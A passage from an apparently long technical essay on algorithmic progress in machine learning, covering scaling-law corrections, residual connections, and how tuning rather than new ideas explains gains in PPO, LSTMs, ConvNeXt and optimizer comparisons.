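| Also lower the learning rate over the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Keep the learning rate constant instead, but tune it and the batch size for each model size | 0.50 |

Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan's lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. Small models needed extra data to get past it, so they seemed to need more data than they really did. Each step also used about half a million tokens, so the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. All these problems distort small runs most and would fade in larger ones.

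Hoffmann and colleagues had the right rule but were mostly wrong about why Kaplan's had failed. They blamed Kaplan's use of one learning-rate schedule for runs of every length. That does raise the loss, but in Porian's experiments correcting it moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and Pearce and Song also found little effect.

### How much compute the correction saves

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the compute multiplier by assuming the Chinchilla formula is correct and working out how much compute a developer would waste by following the Kaplan rule exactly. They got a multiplier of 3.7 at the 2023 budget. The table extends their calculation to other budgets and repeats it with Epoch AI's refitted constants.

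| Compute (FLOPs) | Multiplier, original fit | Multiplier, refitted |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10²² | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 | 7.8 |

The two rules agree at around 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so the multiplier there is almost exactly 1. The Kaplan rule makes models too big at larger budgets and too small at much smaller ones. Like the transformer's gain, this one depends on scale, but it doesn't rise steadily from the smallest budgets. With the original fit, the multiplier stays below 10 up to about 2 × 10²³ FLOPs.

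These figures overstate the correction's actual savings if developers weren't following the Kaplan rule exactly, and Gundlach and colleagues say it is unclear what recipe many of them used. For GPT-3's budget of about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, Gundlach's team's version of the rule prescribes roughly 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The formula implies that following the rule exactly would have wasted compute by a factor of 5 to 11, depending on the fit, while OpenAI's choice wasted it by a factor of 1.6 to 3.

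GPT-3 was typical. Hoffmann and colleagues list five of the largest models of the time, all at most about half the size that this version of the rule prescribes. Most were trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of size, so their developers seem to have been imitating GPT-3 more than carefully applying either rule. Kaplan and colleagues had noted that hardware constraints usually led researchers to train smaller models for longer than was optimal according to their results. For Gopher, the waste was a factor of 2 to 4, which is probably a better estimate of the real saving than the larger numbers in the table.

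### How long others might have taken

The wrong rule stood from January 2020 to March 2022. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests it lasted that long because the error made little difference until training runs became very large, after which someone found it fairly soon, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

The first reason fits the table if two years counts as "soon". The error made almost no difference at 10²⁰ FLOPs, but it already mattered for GPT-3 in 2020. The second reason is weaker, because Porian and colleagues recovered the right exponent with about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs of runs and 2 × 10²⁰ of tuning, together roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. But they knew what answer to look for, and an experiment that small might not have convinced anyone to train a model a quarter the size of Gopher.

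Before Kaplan and colleagues published their mistaken rule, *One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019) correctly recommended increasing model size and data in equal proportion. It suggested about five tokens per parameter at every scale. The evidence was thin because Komatsuzaki compared only three models, of 18 to 128 million parameters, and looked for one ratio that suited them all without testing whether the best ratio changed with size. Kaplan and colleagues cited the paper and noted some parallels with their own results.

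Kaplan and colleagues also found a problem with their own rule. It added data so slowly that, at some compute budget, the loss they predicted would fall below the lowest loss that amount of data allowed. They estimated that this would happen at about 10²⁴ FLOPs, give or take a factor of ten, and recognized that their laws must break down there or earlier. But they also speculated that transformers might reach their best possible performance at that point. Gopher's budget was already close to it. *the scaling inconsistency*, a blog post about a follow-up paper from OpenAI, describes that paper's argument that data would soon replace model size as the main constraint.

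By 2021 OpenAI may have been changing course. The Decoder's *OpenAI*, an article based on a participant's notes from an online meeting, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than GPT-3 but would use much more compute. More training data would fit that description, although Altman mentioned better data and algorithms rather than a new balance between model size and data. Without Hoffmann and colleagues, another laboratory would probably have corrected the rule within about a year. The main reason to expect a longer delay is that these clues had been public for some time and nobody had openly acted on them.

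### Training far beyond the Chinchilla ratio

The Chinchilla rule minimizes the loss for a given amount of training compute, but a company also has to pay to run the model. So many developers now train small models on far more text than they would under the rule. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) traces this approach to the first LLaMA models, whose developers considered running costs when choosing model sizes.

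According to the refitted formula, a model with 34 billion parameters could have reached the same loss as the small Llama 3 with about 650 billion tokens and less than a fifth of the training compute. But running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the larger model would need over four times as much compute to use. The small model took about 6 × 10²³ more FLOPs to train, and it saves that much compute once users have put roughly 11 trillion tokens through it. This estimate is rough because the formula comes from models trained on different text and at much lower ratios of tokens to parameters.

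A compute multiplier counts only training compute, so by that measure this choice loses efficiency. The small Llama 3 used 2 to 5.5 times the training compute needed to reach its loss, depending on the fit. Its ratio of data to model size was more wasteful than GPT-3's by the refitted formula and somewhat less wasteful by the original. The gain from correcting the rule can therefore be missing from measured training efficiency, even when developers use the Chinchilla formula to decide how far to depart from the Chinchilla ratio.

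## Residual connections and networks that could not be trained before

The advances described so far mostly reduced the resources needed for training. Residual connections made it possible to train very deep networks. With the older design, adding layers to such networks had made their results worse. The change is tiny: each small group of layers adds its input to its output.

### Why deeper networks did worse

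In 2015 the best image-recognition networks had between 16 and 30 layers. Adding layers had helped for several years, but past a certain depth it stopped helping. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In a plain network, each layer receives only the output of the layer below. A network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20, even on the training pictures.

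Memorization can't explain this, because a network that had memorized its training pictures would do well on them. The 56-layer network could have at least matched the smaller one if 20 of its layers had copied the smaller network and the other 36 had passed their input along unchanged, but training didn't find that solution.

Kaiming He and colleagues made it easier for a block of layers to learn to pass its input along unchanged. A plain block outputs *F*(*x*), but theirs outputs *x* + *F*(*x*), so training only has to push *F* to zero. The addition has no parameters and takes almost no compute, which makes the comparison with plain networks unusually clean. They tested both kinds of network on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, and measured how often each network's top prediction was wrong on new photographs.

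| Layers | Plain network, errors | Residual network, errors |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers, the residual network learned faster than the plain network but was no more accurate. Increasing the depth to 34 layers made the plain network less accurate and the residual network more accurate.

Residual networks kept improving as layers were added, up to 152. An ensemble of six won the 2015 ImageNet contest. Its top five predictions missed the correct label for 3.57 percent of the test images, compared with 6.66 percent for GoogLeNet, a leading entry from 2014. The 152-layer network also needed less computation per image than the older, 16-layer VGG-16. Replacing VGG-16 with a 101-layer residual network in an object-detection system raised the system's score on a standard test by 28 percent. Residual connections therefore rank high in downstream capability.

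### How the added *x* protects the training signal

To adjust a layer's parameters, the training procedure calculates how the error *E* would change if that layer's output changed slightly. It calculates this quantity, called the gradient, backward from the last layer to the first. In a plain network, each layer multiplies the gradient by its own slope. If every slope is 0.5, only 0.5⁵⁰ of the gradient, or about 10⁻¹⁵, is left after 50 layers, and the early layers learn almost nothing.

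In a residual network, let *x* be the input to an early layer and *y* the output many layers later. Every block in between adds its correction, so if *S* is the sum of those corrections,

*y* = *x* + *S*(*x*)

d*E*/d*x* = d*E*/d*y* × (1 + d*S*/d*x*).

The 1 comes from the added *x*, and it carries the later layer's gradient back in full. The gradient can vanish only if d*S*/d*x* is very close to −1. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes this as unlikely to happen for all the pictures in a training batch at once. But the 1 doesn't keep the gradient from growing too large, so the corrections also have to stay fairly small.

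The 2016 paper tested the explanation by interfering with the added *x* in a 110-layer network, which has 54 residual blocks.

| Output of each block | Errors on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| *x* + *F*(*x*) | 6.61% |
| *F*(*x*) alone | over 20% |
| 0.5*x* + *F*(*x*) | over 20% |
| 0.5*x* + 0.5*F*(*x*) | 12.35% |

Halving *x* in every block leaves 0.5⁵⁴ of it by the end, so the direct path carries almost none of the original signal. The original design also applied another function after each addition. Kaiming He and colleagues moved that function inside *F*, so that *x* could pass along the direct path unchanged, and then trained a 1,001-layer network to an error rate of 4.62 percent. Transformer developers made a similar change when they moved the normalization step.

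Vanishing gradients may not be the whole explanation. The plain networks that He and colleagues tested in 2015 used batch normalization, which rescales the numbers between layers, and the researchers found that the gradients were healthy in size. They guessed that deep plain networks learn exponentially slowly, but training for three times as many steps didn't fix the problem. They left the cause for later study.

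### From the LSTM to Highway Networks

The LSTM updates its memory by *c*(new) = *f* × *c*(old) + *i* × *g*. If both gates are fixed at 1, this becomes *c* + *g*, the old value plus a correction, which is a residual connection between one word and the next. In May 2015 Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, applied the same idea between one layer and the next:

*y* = *T* × *H*(*x*) + (1 − *T*) × *x*.

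*H*(*x*) is what a plain layer would output. The gate *T* is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from *x*. Where *T* is near 0, the layer copies its input. Training starts with *T* close to 0 in every layer, a trick that also came from LSTM research.

The team trained plain and highway networks with up to 100 layers to recognize handwritten digits, trying 40 combinations of settings for each type. The plain networks did worse as they got deeper, while a 100-layer highway network fitted the training data about as well as a 10-layer plain one. A 900-layer network was still in training and had shown no difficulty so far.

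The full paper, *Training Very Deep Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015), followed in July. Its most accurate highway network on CIFAR-10 had 19 layers and an error rate of about 7.5 percent. One with 32 layers did worse, at 8.8 percent, though it had only about half as many parameters. So highway networks had made great depth trainable by the summer of 2015, but nobody had yet shown that it improved accuracy.

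### The priority dispute

Schmidhuber, who co-wrote both highway papers, has argued for the earlier work. His report *Who invented deep residual learning?* (2025) calls the December 2015 paper the most cited scientific article of the century and gives a timeline of the idea's development. According to akmaier's *Five Months in Munich*, a commentary on his claims, Schmidhuber dates residual learning to 1991, when his group was doing research that led to the LSTM.

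The case for crediting Highway Networks is strong. They appeared seven months before residual networks, and their general form has separate gates for *H*(*x*) and *x*. Fixing both gates at 1 gives exactly a residual layer. Kaiming He and colleagues cited Highway Networks and compared results with theirs, but called them "concurrent". That is a stretch, because the Highway Networks paper had been public since May.

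Kaiming He's group replied that their shortcuts have no gates and so can never close, and that highway networks hadn't become more accurate at depths of over 100 layers. In 2016 they added that gates do harm. Their 110-layer network had an error rate of 8.70 percent with highway-style gates and 6.61 percent without them, and it failed altogether when the gates started from the wrong values.

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, answered that this test had used weaker gates than the original highway design, since each gate depended on only one position in the image. They trained 50-layer networks of equal size on ImageNet with the original kind of gate. Two highway versions had top-five error rates of 7.53 and 7.29 percent, compared with 7.17 percent for the residual network. In a small language model, gates helped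 a lot, and replacing them with plain residual connections lost nearly all of the gain. The group had an obvious interest in the outcome, but it showed that the 2016 comparison was unfair to highway networks.

It is probably fairest to credit Srivastava and colleagues with first training very deep networks with a path that carries the input forward, and He and colleagues with finding the simpler version and showing that greater depth improved results. The claim for 1991 is weaker for deep image networks, because nobody applied the LSTM's mechanism across depth instead of time in this way until 2015. The December paper ranks low on conceptual novelty because it removed a component from a published design. Highway Networks ranks somewhat higher, but it also adapted a known mechanism.

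### If the December paper had not appeared

Others would probably have found an equivalent method within six months to a year. Highway Networks were public, and in the later ImageNet experiment they nearly matched residual networks. Tuning them would also have led people towards the simpler design. In the 2016 tests of gates on *x* alone, the error rate fell from 12.86 to 6.91 percent when the gates started almost fully open, letting through about 99.8 percent of *x*. Someone who saw that result would have had good reason to try removing the gates.

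The ImageNet experiment is imperfect evidence, because Greff and colleagues copied the residual network's layout and training schedule and already knew that 50 layers would work. Without that example, a team might have chosen weak gates, as He's group later did, and concluded that highway networks were unsuitable for images.

If Highway Networks had also been missing, the delay would have been longer, perhaps one to two years. Researchers had had the LSTM since the 1990s without getting the idea from it, but interest in very deep networks was recent. Srivastava and colleagues mention another LSTM-inspired model that appeared at about the same time as theirs.

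### When the compute multiplier has no value

A compute multiplier exists only if the old method can eventually match the new one. Going from 18 to 34 layers doubled the plain network's computation per image, from 1.8 to 3.6 billion operations, but made it less accurate. If developers can use more compute only by adding layers, no amount of it will reduce the plain network's error to the residual network's 25.03 percent. The multiplier is then undefined. If it is treated as infinite instead, residual connections rank above the transformer and every other efficiency gain.

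This argument is right about depth, but developers could also use compute to make layers wider or design them differently. PReLU-net, a network without residual connections that He's group had published earlier in 2015, matched the best 34-layer residual network, with top-five error rates of 7.38 and 7.40 percent in the same kind of test. At that level of accuracy, the multiplier is therefore finite. The 152-layer residual network reached 5.71 percent, which none of the older networks in the comparison did. The multiplier could be infinite only at that level, and even there a better plain design might have caught up.

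The value of an enabling change also depends on what it enables. Kaiming He and colleagues trained a residual network with 1,202 layers. It classified nearly every training image correctly but made more errors on new images than their 110-layer network. According to Greff and colleagues, shallower networks had beaten the deep residual networks on all of the original benchmarks by the end of 2016, though some of these shallower networks also had dense shortcuts.

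An infinite multiplier means that the reference algorithm can't reach some level of performance. That's a good reason to rank residual connections above small efficiency gains, but we can't use it to rank them against another change that made something newly possible. The multiplier also stays infinite only until somebody fixes the old method.

### Training without residual connections

In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained plain image networks with ten thousand layers just by choosing the starting parameters carefully. If each layer shrinks a signal by 1 percent, about 10⁻⁴⁴ of it remains after ten thousand layers. They started each layer as an orthogonal transformation, which can rotate a vector but doesn't change its length, so the signal gets through at full strength.

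Good starting values alone may not be enough on harder tasks. *Deep Isometric Learning for Visual Recognition* (2020) reports that a 34-layer network lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy without residual connections and normalization. Training such a network on ImageNet took special starting values, a modified activation function and a penalty that kept the layers close to orthogonal throughout training.

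Transformers are even harder to train without residual connections. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) describes experiments on image transformers in which training failed completely without the residual connections around attention, while removing those around the other small networks did only modest damage. The same paper cites a 2023 method that modifies attention to train transformers without residual connections or normalization, but this method needs about five times as many training steps.

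If each step takes about the same compute, that is a compute multiplier of roughly 5 for residual connections and normalization together. The multiplier was arguably infinite against the plain networks of 2015, but it had become smaller than the transformer's multiplier over the LSTM because the reference algorithm had improved.

The gap may have narrowed further. *Orthogonal Self-Attention* (2026) describes a redesigned transformer, without residual connections or normalization, that matched a standard one on handwritten digits, a very easy test, and trained almost as fast. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) gives a recipe for training transformers without residual connections, using orthogonal starting values and newer optimizers. The practical aim is to avoid the extreme internal values that residual connections produce, which make a model harder to store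 at low precision. The paper still reports a trade-off between accuracy and compressibility.

So there was another way to train these networks, but it came about three years later for images and eight years later for transformers. As with the recurrent alternatives to the transformer, those delays are only weak evidence of how long the field would have taken without residual connections.

### Hyper-connections

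Residual connections stayed almost unchanged for a decade, and *mHC-SSM* (2026) describes them as still ubiquitous in large language models. The main recent attempt to improve them is hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024. The network carries several vectors from layer to layer, usually four, instead of one vector *x*, and a learned matrix mixes them at each layer.

The mixing brings back the old problem, because the signal now passes through a long product of matrices. Growth of 14 percent per layer, for example, would compound to a factor of about 2,600 over 60 layers. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports gains of up to 3,000 in a model with 27 billion parameters. The model's loss jumped partway through training.

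DeepSeek's version allows only matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Suppose two streams hold the values 4 and 2, and each keeps 90 percent of its own value and takes 10 percent of the other's. They become 3.8 and 2.2, and their average is still 3. The product of any number of such matrices meets the same conditions, so the signal can't grow out of control. The software enforces the rule only approximately, by alternately rescaling rows and columns 20 times, and the largest gain fell to about 1.6.

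| Benchmark | Ordinary residual connections | Hyper-connections | DeepSeek's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad exam) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the extra streams, and the constraint mainly made training stable. The final loss was 0.021 lower than with ordinary residual connections. If the model's loss was between 0.25 and 0.5 above the floor and fell with compute as the Chinchilla formula predicts, ordinary connections would have needed about 1.3 to 1.8 times as much compute to match it. This estimate is rough because the formula comes from different models and text. Training took 6.7 percent longer, even after much engineering to limit the extra memory traffic. The advantage shrank only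 slightly between 3 and 27 billion parameters. Measured by compute saved, this is a good tweak, about as large as rotary encoding or Muon.

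## Gains credited to a new idea but traced to tuning

Kaiming He's group could test residual connections on their own, but most new methods come with other changes, such as better settings or extra steps in the code, and people usually credit the new idea with the whole gain. When somebody later tests the parts separately, they sometimes find that most of the gain came from these smaller tweaks.

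### How TRPO and PPO limit each update

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives rewards and adjusts itself to get more of them. It chooses actions using a policy, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. Training alternates between collecting experience with the current policy and raising the probabilities of actions that did better than expected. But that experience is reliable only for judging policies similar to the current one, so a large update can ruin the policy.

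For each action taken, let *r* be its new probability divided by its old one, and let the advantage *A* be how much better it did than expected. TRPO (trust region policy optimization), from 2015, looks for the policy with the highest average *rA* whose action probabilities stay within a fixed distance of the old ones. Enforcing that limit takes a fairly complicated calculation at every update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dropped the limit and changed the objective instead. Their method, PPO, maximizes the average of

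min(*rA*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*),

where clip moves any *r* outside the range to the nearer end of it.

Suppose ε is 0.2, and an action with a probability of 0.10 had an advantage of 5. Raising the probability to 0.12 raises the objective from 5 to 6. Raising it further to 0.15 would make *rA* 7.5, but the clipped term keeps the objective at 6. If the advantage is −5 and the probability has risen to 0.15, the minimum is the unclipped −7.5, and the full penalty pushes the probability back down.

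Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the training objective on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale on which random behavior scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Clipping scored 0.82, the best alternative way of discouraging large updates scored 0.74, and using neither scored −0.39. PPO with clipping also beat a tuned version of TRPO on almost all the tasks. The natural conclusion was that clipping had caused the improvement.

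### What the code contained besides clipping

OpenAI's public PPO code also contained nine additions that the paper barely described or left out, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020). They include normalizing what the program observes, capping extreme rewards and limiting the size of gradients. The team had enough computing power to test four of the nine thoroughly:

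- dividing the rewards by a running measure of their spread
- starting the networks from orthogonal parameters
- lowering the learning rate during training
- limiting how far the network that predicts future rewards can move in one update.

They trained simulated walkers, Humanoid and Walker2d, with all 16 combinations of these four additions, choosing the best learning rate for each combination. The first three all made a significant difference, and PPO needed them to reach its highest rewards.

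The team then compared PPO and TRPO with and without the additions, averaging each result over at least 80 trained programs. They also tried PPO without clipping.

| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO with additions, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

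On Hopper, standard PPO beats plain TRPO by 470 points. Giving TRPO the additions used in standard PPO closes 423 points of that gap, while switching from TRPO to PPO without the additions closes only 99. The share of PPO's lead that comes from the additions depends on the order of the changes. On Walker2d, it is 52 percent when measured by adding them to TRPO and 111 percent when measured by removing them from PPO. Averaging the two orders gives 81 percent for Walker2d, 84 percent for Hopper and 131 percent for Humanoid, where TRPO with the additions beats PPO.

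Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the choice between PPO and TRPO has no significant effect once both use the same additions. Their results don't support so strong a claim, since PPO is clearly ahead on Walker2d and clearly behind on Humanoid. The tuning also wasn't quite equal, because they searched for the best combination of additions for TRPO and for PPO without clipping, but gave standard PPO the combination in OpenAI's code.

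Clipping also limits updates less than its formula suggests. Each round of updates starts at *r* = 1, where clipping has no effect. Once a step moves *r* past the limit in the direction that improves the objective, the clipped term is flat, so it provides no gradient to bring *r* back. In the experiments, the largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit.

The two papers' results differ most on removing clipping, which severely hurt performance in 2017 but often did little harm in 2020. The 2017 score was negative because of one task, which the later team didn't use. Schulman's group also kept most other settings fixed when they removed clipping, while Engstrom's group searched for new ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simplifies the 2020 result by describing PPO without clipping as indistinguishable from the full method, although the version without clipping scored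 13 percent lower on Walker2d.

### Tuned LSTMs and a modernized image network

In 2017 several newer recurrent networks appeared to predict text better than the LSTM. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) compared the LSTM with two of them, the recurrent highway network and NAS, the best design found by an automated search through thousands. They tuned all three with the same automatic program. The scores below are perplexities on a standard collection of text, for networks with 24 to 28 million parameters. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

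| Network | Earlier published score | Score after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

Tuning improved the LSTM by 10.7 points and the recurrent highway network by only 3.2. Melis and colleagues thought this was most likely because the highway network's developers had already tuned it more, which is almost unavoidable when developing a new design. They retrained their best models from different random starting points and judged a gap of 1.0 reliable, so even the LSTM's lead over NAS was probably real.

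The LSTM also did best on a second collection of text. On a third, the tuned LSTM and highway network performed equally well, but neither matched the best published highway network, which had trained for about ten times as long. All three designs are recurrent, so the result doesn't imply that architecture never matters. Transformers later beat LSTMs that had also received some tuning.

Something similar happened in image recognition a few years later. Vision transformers cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. By 2021 they were outperforming convolutional networks, and many researchers credited their use of attention. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) modernized a 50-layer residual network one step at a time, without adding attention.

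| Cumulative change | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original network and training | 76.1% |
| Training procedure from vision transformers | 78.8% |
| Different number of blocks in each stage | 79.4% |
| Picture cut into patches at the start | 79.5% |
| Separate filter for each channel, in a wider network | 80.5% |
| Blocks wider in the middle than at the ends | 80.6% |
| Filters moved to the start of each block | 79.9% |
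| 7×7 filters instead of 3×3 | 80.6% |
| Smoother activation function | 80.6% |
| Fewer activation functions | 81.3% |
| Fewer normalization steps | 81.4% |
| Layer normalization instead of batch normalization | 81.5% |
| Separate layers for shrinking the picture | 82.0% |

Swin, a vision transformer of about the same size, scored 81.3 percent. The training procedure alone closed 2.7 points of the original 5.2-point gap. It used a newer optimizer, many altered copies of the pictures, and 300 passes through the data instead of 90. Some of the gain people had credited to attention therefore came from training more than three times as long. None of the later steps added more than one point.

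The final lead over Swin is slightly overstated, because the team chose among options using the same pictures that produced its reported scores. The finding that the two designs perform about equally well is better supported. It also held for larger networks first trained on a bigger set of pictures, where the new network scored 87.5 percent and Swin 87.3.

### Why misattribution is common

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, partly blame peer review, which rewards technical novelty. A paper that proposes a new network and also happens to use better settings looks like more of an advance than one that reports better settings for an old network. Authors often present several changes together without an ablation, which makes a paper look more substantial because readers assume all the changes are necessary, when one may account for the entire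 gain.

A 2009 study of search technology found that many papers had beaten the same weak baselines, but the improvements never added up to a meaningful gain. This can happen without any researcher being dishonest. A team works on its own method until it beats the published score, then stops, and nobody puts comparable effort into the old method.

Noise makes this worse. If repeated tests of one model give scores with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of ten tests will on average be about 7.7 points above the model's true mean score. A team that tries ten useless changes, tests each once and publishes the best will therefore seem to have found a substantial improvement.

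### Audits of reasoning methods

Scores in recent work on training language models to reason can vary by several points with the random seed or hardware alone. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested published models on mathematics problems. The popular AIME exam has only 30 questions, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points. Across random seeds, scores on the small exams had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, and running a model on different hardware moved its AIME score by up to 8 points.

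The team ran every model ten times on AIME with suitable settings. Several of the models were trained from the same small DeepSeek model with further reinforcement learning.

| Model | 2024 exam | 2025 exam |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's original | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

Open-RS's developers reported gains of 10 to 15 percent, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Of the methods they tested on this model, only DeepScaleR's gave robust gains across benchmarks. Hochlehnert's group may be a little too strict about STILL-3, whose 6-point lead on the 2024 exam is about 2.6 times the standard error of the difference. But that lead shrank to 1.7 points on the newer exam, so STILL-3 may have been fitted too closely to the older one.

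The audit weakens the case for particular recipes more than the case for reinforcement learning. Gains were often large when training started from a model without earlier instruction or reasoning training. One method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 64.3 to 79.4 percent on a larger set of problems, though the original developers' instruction-tuned version scored 82.9 percent. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) also calls the gains from such training substantial.

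Refinements to GRPO, the standard method, have also had mixed results. GRPO samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared it with versions that learn only from correct answers or only from wrong ones. All three did about equally well on science questions, although a 2025 study had found that learning from wrong answers worked better.

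### Adam and SGD

Tuning has also narrowed the gap between Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an older optimizer that researchers long thought unsuitable for transformers. SGD moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, usually averaged over recent steps. Adam also divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so parameters with small gradients still move.

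In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) tuned both optimizers on a 160-million-parameter language model. They varied the batch size (the number of passages the model processes before each update) but kept the total training text at 1.3 billion tokens.

| Passages per batch | Adam's perplexity | SGD's perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.8 | 30.8 |
| 256 | 28.2 | 33.1 |
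| 1,024 | 29.4 | 65.9 |

SGD's loss is 0.07 higher than Adam's with the smallest batches and 0.81 higher with the largest. For the same amount of text, the largest batches allow a sixteenth as many updates as the smallest, and Adam makes much more progress with each one. In long runs with batches of 8 or 16 passages, SGD overtook Adam, even in a model with a billion parameters.

Adam's advantage over SGD is real, but it comes largely from working well with large batches. This matters a great deal to a company with thousands of processors, because large batches let it divide the work of each update among them. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 1.67-fold multiplier for an Adam variant over SGD, but it could have been much smaller or larger with a different batch size.

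In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (2026), Zhang, Islamov and colleagues found the same shift towards Adam as batch size grew in models of text, images, DNA and graphs. The batch size at which Adam overtook SGD varied, and was much larger for images. Careful tuning didn't close the gap at large batch sizes, where SGD's final loss on text was still about 8 percent higher than Adam's in a small transformer.

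Newer optimizers have faced similar audits. Wen and colleagues blame some of the exaggerated claims on researchers who reused one optimizer's settings for another. Rankings of the newer methods also change with training conditions such as batch size. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) reports that a variant of the SOAP optimizer performs best with batches of 128,000 tokens, while the older Shampoo performs best with batches of 2 million.

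### Credit for making tuning easier

One reply to these audits is that an idea can be valuable because it makes good results easier to get. A method that works after five tuning attempts is more useful than one that needs five hundred to do as well, although an audit with unlimited tuning would rate them equally. Adam arguably deserves this kind of credit. Srećković and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Adam performed well over a wide range of settings, while SGD was very sensitive to the choice of settings.

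PPO's claim is weaker. Changing a basic reinforcement-learning program into PPO takes only a few lines of code, and PPO works with kinds of networks that TRPO can't handle. But PPO isn't easy to tune. According to the survey for economists, researchers in 2022 listed 37 details needed to reproduce its results on Atari games. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that "the implementation is part of the algorithm".

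An idea can also prompt other people to try things. Liu and colleagues write that all their design changes came from vision transformers, and that researchers had already studied each one separately in convolutional networks. Nobody had combined them. Attention wasn't necessary for the accuracy, but the transformers' success probably led researchers to combine the changes sooner, perhaps by years. PPO has had a similar influence, since GRPO uses the same sort of clipping.

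People can use this reply to defend almost any idea unless somebody checks it. Researchers can measure ease of tuning by giving each method the same small number of trials and comparing the results. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) describes a stricter version from the AlgoPerf competition, in which one fixed group of settings has to work on nine different tasks. Influence on other researchers is much harder to measure, and belongs under counterfactual delay rather than the compute multiplier.

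### What a fair test holds constant

A fair test gives both methods the same data, training compute and tuning effort. Each method should be tuned separately, because settings chosen for one can handicap the other. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers, recommends that researchers report how many trials each method received and whether the baselines had the same budget. Researchers also need to retune after removing a component, as the disagreement over clipping shows.

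Some experimental settings have no neutral value. A test of Adam against SGD can compare them at the same batch size or at the best batch size for each, and the winner at one shared batch size may not be the winner when each uses its best. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) similarly notes that a speedup depends on whether it is measured in tokens, steps, FLOPs or seconds, and on the target loss or score.

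If a new method comes with other changes, researchers should test both the old and new methods with and without those changes, as Engstrom's group did. They should also repeat each run with different random seeds, choose the settings on one set of problems and report scores on another, and test models of several sizes.

These tests are expensive. Testing every combination of PPO's nine additions would take 512 versions, each with its own tuning and repeated runs, and for a large language model even two full training runs may be too many. Lipton and Steinhardt accept that waiting for such tests isn't always worthwhile. The 2012 paper that made neural networks the leading approach to image recognition introduced several techniques without ablations, and some of them later proved unnecessary. But its results were so strong, and its experiments so expensive, that a delay might have harmed the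 field more than the confusion did.

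## AlphaGo, AlphaZero and chess engines

Between 2015 and 2017, DeepMind took computer Go from below professional level to far above the best human players. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence that AI makes large, sudden gains. Hanson and Christiano thought it showed much less. Chess is a test of their arguments because programmers had already spent decades improving chess engines when DeepMind applied the same methods to the game.

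Ratings in both games use the Elo scale. A player who is *d* points ahead of an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 200 points gives 76 percent, and a lead of 1,000 gives 99.7 percent.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

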